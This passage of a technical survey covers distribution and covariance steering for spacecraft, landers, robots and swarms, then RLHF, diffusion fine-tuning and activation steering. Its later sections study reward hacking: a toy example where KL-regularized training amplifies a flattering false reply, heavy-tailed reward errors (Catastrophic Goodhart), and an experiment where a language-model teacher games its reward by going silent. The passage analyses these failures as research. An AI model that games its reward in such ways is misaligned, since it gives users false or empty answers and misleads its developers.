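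A small Wasserstein set can also exclude rare, large failures. A set of radius 5 cm includes a fault that throws the cart 5 m off course only if the fault happens in at most one run in 10,000, because $0.0001\times5^2 = 0.05^2$. If the same fault happens once in 1,000 runs, it lies outside the set, and enlarging the radius to include it would add more than a metre to the 1% margin.

Some events do not fit into any set of noise distributions, whatever its radius. A person walking into the cart's path changes which positions are dangerous but not the noise. A broken sensor changes the feedback loop. Suppose the cart is half a metre to the left of zero when its sensor freezes, and the feedback gain is −0.5. The filter's estimate settles at 31 cm to the left, so the controller commands a move of 15 cm to the right at every step. The cart reaches a wall 2 m to the right of zero after about 16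 steps.

The filter still reports the same error variance, because it calculates that variance without using the readings. Comparing each reading with the prediction does not reveal the fault either, because they differ by only 35 cm and the predicted standard deviation of that difference is 67 cm. A separate check for identical readings would catch the fault within a few steps, but only if the designers had included one.

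## Tests on spacecraft, vehicles and groups of robots

Researchers have tried distribution steering on models of many machines, and all the tests described in this section were simulations. A simulation can show whether an approximation, such as linearized dynamics or a Gaussian margin, causes problems. It helps little with events like the frozen sensor in the previous section, which happen in a simulation only if somebody programs them.

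### Rendezvous within a line of sight

Pilipovsky and Tsiotras simulate a 300 kg spacecraft approaching another in a circular orbit 800 km above the Earth. It starts about 175 m away and has 15 four-second steps to arrive. It must stay inside a line-of-sight region with flat faces, with a total permitted risk of 3%. Each component of its thrust has a hard limit of 30 N.

Almost all the uncertainty is present at the start. The initial standard deviation is 3.2 m in each position coordinate and 1 m/s in each velocity coordinate, and the controller must halve both. Noise during the flight moves the spacecraft by only about a tenth of a millimetre per step, so the controller mainly has to correct the initial error. Full thrust changes the velocity by 0.4 m/s per step, so removing an error of 1 m/s takes several steps. Pilipovsky and Tsiotras acknowledge that the thrusters may saturate during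 the first ten steps.

They compare one long plan, with equal or optimized shares of the risk, with two controllers that plan repeatedly:

| Controller | Total risk |
|---|---|
| One plan, optimized shares | 2.998% |
| One plan, equal shares | 1.23% |
| Repeated planning with covariance steering | 1.13% |
| Repeated planning with an older method | 0.105% |

The older method found a solution only with a thrust limit more than five times as high, so its low risk applies to a much more powerful spacecraft. The optimized figure was probably calculated by adding separate risks.

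The published parameters cannot all be correct. With an acceleration limit of 10 cm/s², a spacecraft that starts and finishes at rest can move at most 90 m along any axis in 60 seconds. Orbital effects add only a few metres, but the spacecraft has to cover 120 m along one axis. The comparison between equal and optimized shares may well still hold after a correction, but another group could not reproduce the figures from the stated set-up.

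### Powered descent: thrust held in reserve

Without noise, a landing that uses the least fuel runs the engine at its minimum or maximum thrust at every moment. This leaves no room for feedback. If a gust pushes the lander down while the engine is at full thrust, the controller cannot increase the thrust to compensate.

In *Minimum-Fuel Powered Descent in the Presence of Random Disturbances*, Ridderhof and Tsiotras narrow the range of planned thrust to leave room for feedback corrections. Suppose an engine can run between 30% and 80% of full thrust, and feedback varies the thrust with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. To keep the probability of crossing each limit to 0.1%, the planned thrust must stay 3.09 standard deviations away from it, between about 39% and 71%.

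The size of this reserve depends on the feedback, and the feedback depends on the plan. A lander gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the same force accelerates it more later on, and this applies to gusts as well as to thrust. Ridderhof and Tsiotras handle the circularity by iterating:

1. Plan the average path and thrust with a convex program.
2. Compute how the mass falls along that path.
3. For that mass profile, find the covariance steering policy, which has a closed form.
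4. Compute the covariance of the thrust command, update the reserve, and plan the path again.

The method treats the mass as known in advance, which requires the feedback to be small compared with the planned thrust. This makes the estimate of fuel consumption slightly too low. If feedback adds sideways thrust in two directions, each with a standard deviation of 10% of the planned thrust, average fuel consumption rises by about 1%.

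The simulated scenario resembles the arrival of the Mars Science Laboratory, which delivered the Curiosity rover. The lander is 1,500 m up, moving forward at 100 m/s and down at 75 m/s, when it receives a command to divert to a site 2,000 m behind it. A random force acts on the lander throughout, and the throttle must stay within its limits with 99.9% probability.

This limit applies to the engine, but the mission's success depends on where and how fast the lander touches down. Keeping the throttle in range does not guarantee a safe landing, and the engine can saturate briefly without harm. Ridderhof and Tsiotras suggest that a better constraint would limit the final covariance and allow the thrust to saturate.

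### How much fuel to carry

A spacecraft must carry enough fuel for an unlucky flight, so mission designers care more about a high percentile of fuel use than about the average. The square-root method of Kumagai and Oguri can use this kind of objective. It bounds each burn the same way as the thrust limit described earlier, by the size of the planned thrust plus a multiple of the command's largest standard deviation. The multiple is 3.37 for the 99th percentile of thrust in three dimensions.

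The sum of these bounds is a conservative estimate of the fuel for a whole flight. For 100 equal burns, each with a planned size of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in every direction, the bounds add up to about 117. If the errors in different burns are independent, the 99th percentile of the total is only about 101, because smaller burns partly offset larger ones. The objective is useful for comparing policies, but simulation gives a better estimate of the tank size needed.

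### Aerocapture

In aerocapture, a spacecraft arriving at a planet flies through the atmosphere and uses drag to slow down enough to enter orbit. This saves a lot of fuel, but the density of the upper atmosphere is hard to predict. The spacecraft leaves the atmosphere too fast if the air is thinner than expected and too slowly if it is denser.

During aerocapture, the capsule's only control is its bank angle. The capsule produces some lift, and it rolls to point that lift up, down or sideways. After leaving the atmosphere, the spacecraft corrects its orbit with its engine. The total change of speed in this correction, $\Delta V$, determines the fuel required. *Robust Sampling-Based Covariance Steering for Aerocapture Guidance* (Rose, Jewison and How, 2026) minimizes a high percentile of $\Delta V$.

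The model represents atmospheric density as a random function of altitude with a known mean and covariance. In the Mars version, the standard deviation is 38% of the average density at 120 km and 9% at 60 km. Errors at neighbouring altitudes are strongly correlated, so the drag on the spacecraft so far gives some information about the air below. The feedback uses the whole history of the flight, as in earlier history-dependent policies.

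The repeated linearization described earlier handles the dynamics, but $\Delta V$ is also a curved function of the exit state, with a kink where the spacecraft hits its target altitude exactly. A linear approximation at the average exit state can be inaccurate in the difficult cases. Rose and colleagues add six simulated flights that start three standard deviations from the average entry state, one in each direction along three axes. They estimate the percentile of $\Delta V$ around each flight and minimize the largest of the six estimates. The objective is deliberately pessimistic because it counts the uncertainty at entry twice, in the choice of starting points and in the covariance around each flight.

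The comparison is with an earlier covariance steering method by Ridderhof and Tsiotras that linearizes around a single flight. Each case has 5,000 simulated flights with nonlinear dynamics, random entry states and random atmospheres. All figures are in m/s:

| Case | Method | Median | 99th percentile | 99.7th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, small entry errors | Earlier | 285 | 344 | 470 | 551 |
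| | New | 288 | 326 | 398 | 463 |
| Mars, larger speed errors | Earlier | 287 | 449 | 527 | 648 |
| | New | 287 | 382 | 453 | 605 |
| Uranus | Earlier | 92 | 306 | 475 | 664 |
| | New | 93 | 264 | 419 | 586 |

The new method hardly changes fuel use on a typical flight but reduces it on the worst ones. At Uranus, the two methods need similar amounts of fuel in the easiest 95% of cases, and the new one consistently needs less in the other 5%. The 99.7th percentile depends on the worst 15 of 5,000 flights, so the size of the savings is less certain than whether the new method saves fuel.

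As in powered descent, the planned bank angle at Mars must leave some control in reserve for feedback corrections. If the atmosphere were known exactly, the best manoeuvre would point the lift fully one way and then switch once to the other. Under uncertainty, the plan includes a middle phase in which the lift points sideways. Feedback can then move the switch earlier or later, depending on the atmospheric density the spacecraft meets.

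A percentile of fuel use does not directly limit the probability of losing the spacecraft. If 0.2% of flights escaped into space, the 99.7th percentile could still be low. Escape is a concern at Uranus because the target orbit is so elongated that a spacecraft leaving the atmosphere on the right path is only about 0.5 km/s below escape speed, and the new method produces slightly higher exit speeds than the earlier one. The reported values are all finite, which suggests that every simulated spacecraft was captured. But even 5,000 flights without an escape would only put the probability of escape below about 0.06%, with 95% confidence and for the assumed atmosphere.

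### Path integral control on a narrow track

Path integral control copes with irregular costs but, as explained earlier, does not limit the probability of a collision. Balci, Bakolas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Covariance Steering Based Tube-MPPI*, add covariance steering as a filter on its output. At every time step the controller does the following:

1. Path integral control proposes a path, starting from a predicted state.
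2. For each point on the path and each round obstacle, the controller draws the tangent to the obstacle at its nearest point. The side away from the obstacle is safe.
3. Covariance steering finds the policy that stays closest to the proposed path while keeping the probability of crossing each tangent to at most 1% at each step.
4. The vehicle carries out the first command, including feedback on the difference between the real state and the predicted one.

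Using tangents avoids the difficult task of choosing safe convex regions. The tangents exist even if the proposed path cuts through an obstacle, and they then push the path out of it. But tangents at successive points on a bad path can point in very different directions and leave the problem with no solution, so the filter plans only a few steps ahead. The safety problem also omits a final covariance target, because the tangents already define where the vehicle must not go.

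An earlier controller by Yin and colleagues combined the two methods differently, using covariance steering to draw better sample paths for path integral control. Balci and colleagues object that the controller's final mean and covariance are hard to tune and that it does not enforce safety limits explicitly.

The preprint of the filter paper, *Constrained Covariance Steering Based Tube-MPPI* (2021), reports a test on a ring-shaped track with a radius of 2 units and a width of 0.25. The vehicle is a point whose acceleration the controller sets directly. The comparison covers standard path integral control and a "tube" version, which plans from a predicted state and uses an ordinary regulator to hold the vehicle near the plan. Each controller drove 15 runs of 200 steps:

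| Controller | Runs that left the track | Average speed | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard path integral control | 15 of 15 | 2.46 | 44.1 |
| Tube version | 13 of 15 | 2.37 | 47.9 |
| With covariance steering | 2 of 15 | 2.33 | 58.6 |

The filter made the vehicle much safer at almost the same speed. The cost was higher because the cost function in this test increases smoothly with distance from the centreline and has no extra penalty for leaving the track, so filtering out unsafe commands does not lower the cost. This is a fair test of the filter with a poor cost function, but it may overstate the benefit with a good one.

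Fifteen runs are too few to measure the failure rate well, since two failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The formal limit is even looser. A 1% risk at each of 200 steps would allow 87% of runs to fail if violations at different steps were independent. The tube version, which has no such limit, failed in 87% of its runs. The filter therefore did better in practice than its guarantee required, and the guarantee alone would not have distinguished it from the tube version.

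The stated noise is also implausibly large, with a variance of 0.005 per step in each position coordinate, or a standard deviation of 0.07. The track extends 0.125 to either side, so this noise would put even a perfectly centred vehicle outside it about 8% of the time, and practically every run of 200 steps would fail. The simulation must have used weaker noise, perhaps by multiplying the variance by the time step of 0.05.

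In a second test, with several obstacles and strong noise, the preprint shows ten paths for each of two controllers. The tube controller reached the goal but hit obstacles, despite a heavy penalty for collisions. The filtered controller avoided the obstacles.

The planner normally starts from a prediction and resets to the measured state only when the predicted covariance exceeds a threshold. Between resets, the 1% limit applies to the range of outcomes expected at the last reset. A vehicle that has since drifted close to an obstacle may face a much higher risk, which is the flat-tyre problem from the section on repeated planning. If the noise covariance is unknown, Balci and colleagues recommend overestimating it. This makes the planner more cautious, but it preserves the limit if the estimate is a true upper bound and the noise is Gaussian.

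### PRISM: shrinking the spread before moving

A robot moving around a building needs plans for many routes, and solving a new covariance steering problem for each one would be slow. Joining short plans works only if each ends with a distribution from which the next can start. *PRISM* separates controlling the covariance from planning the mean's path. The robot first stays in place and uses feedback to shrink its covariance to a standard size. It then moves while repeating a fixed cycle of feedback gains that keeps the covariance within a known bound, so only the mean's path through the building has to be planned in this phase.

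This works if the motors are strong enough to shrink the covariance. Take the cart that moves in steps with noise of 0.3 m and a motor limit of 0.5 m, and allow a 1% probability of exceeding the limit in each direction. The standard deviation of the feedback command can then be at most $0.5/2.33 = 0.215$ m. When the cart's standard deviation is $\sigma \ge 0.215$ m, the smallest it can be after one step is

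$$\sqrt{(\sigma - 0.215)^2 + 0.3^2}.$$

This is less than $\sigma$ whenever $\sigma$ exceeds 0.32 m. A cart that starts with a standard deviation of 1 m can therefore reduce it to 0.84 m after one step, 0.69 m after two and 0.33 m after seven. The standard deviation cannot stay below 0.32 m.

For a general system, *PRISM* uses semidefinite programs to find two thresholds for the covariance. Below the lower one, noise prevents the covariance from shrinking further within a chosen number of steps. Above the upper one, the feedback would need more force than the motors can supply or would break another limit, such as one on speed. *PRISM* proves that a covariance between the two thresholds can always shrink to the lower one in a finite number of steps. Near obstacles, the robot must also have enough free space around it for the spread that occurs while the covariance shrinks.

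The planner next moves every wall inwards by the margin that the standard covariance requires and divides the remaining space into overlapping convex regions. Each region becomes a node in a graph, with edges between regions that overlap. For a new request, the planner shrinks the starting covariance and searches the graph for a route. Finally, it shortens the route and reoptimizes the mean and covariance together.

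*PRISM* proves that this procedure always finds a path under several conditions. The robot must be at rest on average at the start and the goal, the start covariance must fit the surrounding space, the goal covariance must be at least as large as the lower threshold, and the free space must remain connected after the walls move inwards. If moving the walls closes a corridor, the planner may miss a route that a smaller covariance would have allowed.

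The tests use a linear model of a quadrotor moving in a plane, with six state variables and steps of 0.2 seconds. Each limit on position, speed or thrust has a permitted risk of 1%. The measure of success is *coverage*, the share of start distributions for which a planner finds a path:

| Test in a cluttered field | *PRISM* | Other planners |
|---|---|---|
| Starts that meet the conditions of the theorem | 100% | Fell as the noise increased |
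| Moving starts with large covariance | 97–100% | Below 45% |

The first row mainly confirms the theorem, since its test cases were built to satisfy the theorem's conditions. The second row is better evidence because the theorem does not cover its cases. In an office building, *PRISM* was also the only planner to find routes through passages 5 cm wider than the robot. Keeping the risk of hitting each wall to 1% there requires the robot's sideways position to have a standard deviation of about 1 cm.

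*PRISM* prepared its graph in under a minute for the office and in four to five minutes for the cluttered field. A standard planner that grows a random tree of paths took eight to eleven hours in the office. Once *PRISM*'s graph was ready, a request took 0.65 seconds on average and 1.1 seconds at most, and the final optimization typically added six seconds. On the 24-core processor used in the tests, this is fast enough to plan a ten-second flight beforehand but not to react to a person who steps into the corridor.

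Much of the cost reduction comes from the final stage, which also works with other planners' routes. On the cluttered field, it reduced the median cost of an earlier covariance-steering planner from 311 to 111, compared with 98 for *PRISM* with the same stage.

Coverage measures whether a plan exists, not how often the quadrotor collides. The median path after optimization lasts 9.8 seconds, or 49 steps, so a 1% collision risk at each step could total as much as 49% for a single wall. Most steps are probably far safer, but dividing a total risk of 1% among them would rule out some of the narrow passages.

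### Keeping robots apart

When several robots share a space, each one is a moving obstacle for the others. Consider two carts on the same line, each 0.5 m long, so that they collide if their centres come closer than 0.5 m. If their positions are independent and Gaussian, the distance between them is Gaussian too, with variance $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2$. The probability of a collision at one moment is at most $\varepsilon$ if

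$$\mu_2 - \mu_1 \;\ge\; 0.5 + \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}.$$

With standard deviations of 0.3 m and a 1% limit, the means must be at least 1.49 m apart. In a plane, each robot must stay outside a circle around the other, which is not a convex condition. The usual remedy is again to replace the circle with a tangent, perpendicular to the line between the robots' latest planned positions.

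One central computer could plan for everyone, but the problem grows quickly with the number of robots. In 2021 Augustinos Saravanos and colleagues instead let each robot solve its own covariance steering problem and used the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM) to bring the plans into agreement. Each robot keeps a copy of its nearest neighbours' plans along with its own. The robots repeat three steps:

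1. Each robot finds the best plan for itself and its copies, subject to the separation constraints and a penalty for departing from the last agreed plans.
2. Robots exchange their proposals and average all the versions of each plan.
3. Each robot adjusts a set of prices according to how far its proposal was from the average.

Suppose two carts have target stopping points at 0 m and 1 m, but they need to be 1.5 m apart. Each cart's cost is its squared distance from its target. In the first round, each cart proposes moving 17 cm itself while the other moves 33 cm, though these numbers depend on the penalty weight. The proposals average 25 cm for each cart, which is also the best joint solution. In the second round, each cart proposes 22 cm for itself and 28 cm for the other, and the disagreement continues to shrink by a factor of three per round.

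The separation is guaranteed only once the plans agree. If both carts had to follow their own proposals after the first round, they would be only 1.33 m apart, and the probability of a collision would be 2.5% instead of the planned 0.9%. Robots that run out of time could use the averaged plan instead, but it may violate other limits when the problem is not convex.

The limit on collision risk also has to cover every pair of robots, and a hundred robots form 4,950 pairs. If the pairs share the risk equally, keeping the total probability of a collision at one moment to 1% allows each pair a risk of only about two in a million. In the example, this raises the required separation from 1.49 m to 2.46 m. Distant pairs have almost no chance of colliding, so a better allocation would give most of the risk to neighbouring pairs.

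### Limits on crowding

For a large swarm, even a separate plan for each robot becomes impractical, and the designer controls the density instead. A limit on crowding is then a cap on the expected number of robots per square metre. If $N$ robots have a Gaussian distribution in the plane with covariance $\Sigma$, the density is highest at the centre, and the cap is

$$\frac{N}{2\pi\sqrt{\det\Sigma}} \;\le\; \rho_{\max}.$$

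If density is capped at one robot per square metre, a round swarm of 100 robots needs a standard deviation of at least 4 m in each direction. This minimum spread can conflict in a narrow space with the safety limits in earlier sections, which set a maximum spread. The density constraint is convex in $\Sigma$, so a semidefinite program can handle it.

For densities of other shapes, the planner can divide the space into cells and treat the density $p$ and the flow $m = pu$ as unknowns. The Fokker–Planck equation is linear in both, the effort $\|m\|^2/p$ is convex, and the cap $p \le p_{\max}$ limits the density in each cell. This makes the problem convex, although the original one, with the product $pu$, is not.

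A cap on the density doesn't keep individual robots apart. If robots are placed independently at one per square metre, a given robot has a 54% chance of finding another within half a metre. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a density of about one robot per 78 square metres. In practice, a swarm needs a separate rule that makes each robot avoid its neighbours, and that rule changes the motion the planner used to compute the density.

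### When the test noise matches the design noise

When studies report both predicted and observed risk, the two usually agree. For example, in the nonlinear test by Ridderhof and colleagues, the observed risk stayed just below its limit, but the simulated noise came from the same distribution the controller was designed for. Such agreement is mostly a check on the mathematics and code.

The match matters more for stricter limits. If the state is Gaussian but its standard deviation is larger than the designer assumed, a plan that just meets its limit has the following true risk:

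| Intended risk | Spread 10% larger | 20% larger | 50% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.50% | 2.0% |
| 1 in a million | 8 in a million | 37 in a million | 770 in a million |

If the true standard deviation of a Gaussian error is 20% larger than assumed, a 1% risk rises less than threefold, but a one-in-a-million risk rises 37-fold. Few of the tests would detect the 37-fold increase, since even 10,000 runs would probably contain no accident at either rate.

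Some studies deliberately used noise that differed from what the plan assumed, most clearly in the tests of robust controllers described in the previous section. There, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, and Renganathan and colleagues, used noise that was stronger or had heavier tails than the ordinary plan assumed.

The Uranus test by Rose and colleagues is only partly independent of the controller's design. The controller uses only the mean and covariance of 1,000 atmospheres from the model UranusGRAM, while the test flies through 5,000 new ones. The results therefore include the effects of any departure from a Gaussian distribution and of flying at a different altitude than planned. But both sets of atmospheres come from the same model, which relies heavily on Voyager 2 observations from the 1980s, so any error in the model would affect both the design and the test. Designing with one atmosphere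 model and testing with another would be harder and more informative.

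## Learned policies, generative models and language models

A language model writes a reply by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. An image generator turns random noise into a picture through many small steps. Developers steer both kinds of model much as an engineer steers the cart, by rewarding better outcomes and penalizing departures from the starting process. But here the starting process is learned from data, and often the measure of a good outcome is too, so both can contain errors that nobody has noticed.

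### Reward minus divergence

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare a language model's replies, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the language model to earn more predicted reward. The reward model is most reliable for replies like those it has seen. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, the *base policy* $\pi_0$:

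$$\max_\pi\;\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $y$ is a reply, $r(y)$ its reward and $\beta$ the price of divergence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must add up to one, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

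$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Since $\lambda$ is the same for every reply,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model has three possible replies. A dull one has probability 60% and reward 0, and a helpful one has probability 39% and reward 1. A flattering but false one has probability 1% and reward 5, because the reward model scores it too high.

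| $\beta$ | Dull | Helpful | False | Divergence from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 |
| 5 | 54% | 43% | 2.5% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 44% | 47% | 9% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 19% | 34% | 47% | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 98% | 4.46 |

At $\beta = 2$, the false reply is already nine times as common as before, while the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

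The base policy is the reference process of a Schrödinger bridge, and $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the function $\varphi$ at the deadline. The designer of a bridge specifies the final distribution and solves for $\varphi$, whereas in RLHF the designer specifies the reward, which then determines the final distribution. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so fine-tuning is distribution steering towards $\pi^*$, which nobody has inspected. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the multi-step version, in which a policy's shortfall from the optimum equals $\beta$ times its expected total divergence from the optimal policy along the run.

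### Fine-tuning image generators

The link to control is closer still for diffusion models and the related flow-matching models, which produce an image by following a differential equation from Gaussian noise $X(0)$ to a finished sample $X(1)$. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, add a control to the base model's drift $b$:

$$dX = \big(b(X,t) + \sigma(t)\,u(X,t)\big)\,dt + \sigma(t)\,dw.$$

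The objective is to maximize the expected reward of the finished image minus a penalty of half the control effort. This penalty equals the KL divergence between the distributions of controlled and uncontrolled paths.

However, this does not quite produce the distribution $\pi^*$ above, because the control cannot change a run's starting noise. Suppose half of the starting points lead to a good image with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, so the base model succeeds half the time. Under $\pi^*$, a reward of $\log 3$ for a good image would raise the success rate to 75%. The controlled model instead succeeds 96% of the time from the first half and 25% from the second, which averages to 61%. If sampling adds no noise along the way, the starting point fully determines the image, and the optimal policy leaves the model unchanged.

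The remedy is a *memoryless* noise schedule, which adds so much noise early on that the finished image is independent of the starting point. For the common flow-matching model that mixes noise and image in proportions $1-t$ and $t$, it is

$$\sigma(t)^2 = \frac{2(1-t)}{t},$$

which is infinite at the start and zero at the end. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of models, fine-tuning must use this schedule if the model is afterwards to sample correctly at any noise level, including none.

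Adjoint matching trains the control by running the current model, computing the gradient of the reward at the finished image, and carrying that gradient backwards in time through the base model. The control network is then fitted to the result by least squares. The backward step leaves out terms that average to zero at the optimum. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) points out that the result is generally not the true gradient, but that the optimum stays the same.

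In tests on text-to-image generation, all sampling without added noise, the results were:

| Model | Match to prompt (ClipScore) | Human preference (HPS v2) | Diversity (DreamSim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1, an earlier method | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint Matching, reward weight 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, reward weight 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

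Adjoint Matching improves the images but reduces their diversity by a quarter to a third, compared with half for the earlier method. The reward weight corresponds to $1/\beta$, so at a weight of 12,500, one extra point of reward offsets up to 12,500 nats of divergence. A KL term therefore does not guarantee that a model stays close to its base.

### Steering activations

Unlike fine-tuning, *activation steering* changes a language model's internal state as it generates text, without changing its weights. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a vector, called its *activation*. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) collects activations from both desired behaviour, such as truthful answers, and undesired behaviour. It then formulates the move from the undesired distribution to the desired one as a Schrödinger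 bridge.

In the four models studied, the lengths of the activation vectors vary by only 2.5–7.3% within a layer, so the method treats activations as points on a sphere and changes only their direction. The reference process is Brownian motion on that sphere. For a finite set of samples, each pair of an undesired and a desired activation gets a reference weight $e^{-d^2/2\varepsilon}$, where $d$ is the angle between them, and the Sinkhorn iteration computes the correction factors. As the model generates text, the method moves the current activation towards desired samples and away from undesired ones, giving more weight to nearby samples.

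On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the main score combines truthfulness with informativeness:

| Model | Unsteered | Best earlier method | Bridge method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 43.0 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 69.2 | 69.7 |

The bridge method scores much higher than no steering on three of the models, but its lead over the best competing method is clear only on LLaMA, because its scores vary by 0.5 to 1.9 points between runs. Mistral's share of truthful answers rose from 42% to 85%, while its share of informative answers fell from 95% to 80%. In a separate test, steering cut toxicity by 41–54%.

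The fitted bridge also provides a *support gate*, which weakens or switches off the steering when a prompt looks unlike the data used to fit the bridge. Without one, several earlier methods did much worse on school mathematics or general knowledge after steering for truthfulness. Dalili and colleagues added a simpler gate to four steering methods on LLaMA. It returned all four to nearly unsteered accuracy on those tests but lowered their TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Much of the benefit on unfamiliar prompts therefore seems to come from reducing or withholding the steering, whatever the method. If the steering is meant for safety, though, such a gate also weakens or removes the protection on those prompts.

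The link to the bridge is looser than in fine-tuning. The method sets the size of each step by separate rules, and Dalili and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved the practical rule optimal. The method also does not guarantee that the steered activations end up with the desired distribution. Its reference is a random walk on a sphere rather than the model's own behaviour, so minimising the change from that reference does not show that the model stays close to its normal behaviour.

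### Rare, very large reward errors

RLHF uses the model's own behaviour as its reference, and its KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage when the reward is wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that whether the penalty succeeds depends on the tails of the error. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a reply and $X$ is the reward model's error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that $X$ exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

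If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, the sum $Z$ in the formula for $\pi^*$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so no optimum exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies then achieve arbitrarily high mean reward with arbitrarily small divergence, by making extreme errors slightly less rare. For example, if the error $X$ follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, raising the probability of an error above 100 to 1% increases the mean reward by about 1.5, with a divergence of 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of an error above 10,000 to 0.01% gives the same increase with a divergence of only 0.0017 nats. With a standard Gaussian error, an increase of 1.5 requires a divergence of at least 1.1 nats. In the heavy-tailed examples, almost all replies stay the same, so their average true value hardly improves, provided that $V$ itself has light tails.

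The opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If $V$ has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can make the expected true value arbitrarily large.

Real reward models may have light tails, which is the safe case. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the larger one's rewards for 16,000 ordinary chatbot replies looked roughly Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The highest reward they found was 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chatbot would write that sequence with a probability of only about $e^{-1340}$. Using it in 1% of replies would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out others with higher rewards or higher probabilities.

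Light tails do not guarantee that optimizing a learned reward improves true quality, because the independence assumption probably fails. Other researchers have found that true quality declines when training optimizes a learned reward too far, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that replies with large errors also tend to be bad. Capping the reward removes heavy tails but can introduce another error. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

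### A base policy that only imitates

The bridge argument's one firm protection is that steering at finite divergence cannot add behaviour with zero probability under the reference. This protection is weaker when the reference is a learned policy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base policy that imitates trusted people by Bayesian prediction. In a situation unlike any in its data, the policy cannot rule out actions that those people would never take, so it gives those actions some probability, which reinforcement learning can then increase.

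The direction of the divergence matters. Training an imitator makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{base})$ small, and fine-tuning limits $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{base})$, but both can be tiny while $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{trusted})$ is infinite. If the trusted people never take an action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator. Its divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

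The main theorem concerns the first occurrence of some new event. For every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, there is another that makes the same predictions until the event and predicts reward-maximizing behaviour afterwards. Both fit all earlier data equally well, so a Bayesian imitator that favours short programs must assign the second a probability that depends only on how many extra bits it takes to describe. If the event and the reward together need 20 extra bits, that probability is about one in a million, and a policy can switch to maximizing reward for a one-off penalty of about 14 nats. More training data makes simple new events scarcer, though extremely slowly, and does not lower the probability of the switch when one occurs.

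Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The trained policy played a teacher, the unmodified model played the student, and the reward measured how positive the student's replies were. A hard limit held the policy's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so mutual silence gave a steady reward. Most of the policy's divergence came from the first few silences. After that, the base model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence.

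GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 85%. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain such a teacher. The total matters more than the rate per token, which can make a limit sound strict: 20 nats over 256 tokens is only 0.08 nats per token. When they lengthened the conversation but kept the same total, silence became no rarer with 10 nats and more common with 20.

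The experiment is weaker than the theorem because it doesn't test a pattern that is simple because it maximizes reward, as the theory describes. The policy exploits silence, which is simple for other reasons and which the base model is likely to continue. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the theorem describes an idealized predictor that no one can build.

Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps every model that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three plausible models of a driver give an action probabilities of 5%, 2% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. As long as the true model of the driver is among the plausible ones, limiting divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the driver. Nobody yet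 knows how to compute the imitator for a large model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible.

### Small changes in action, large changes in state

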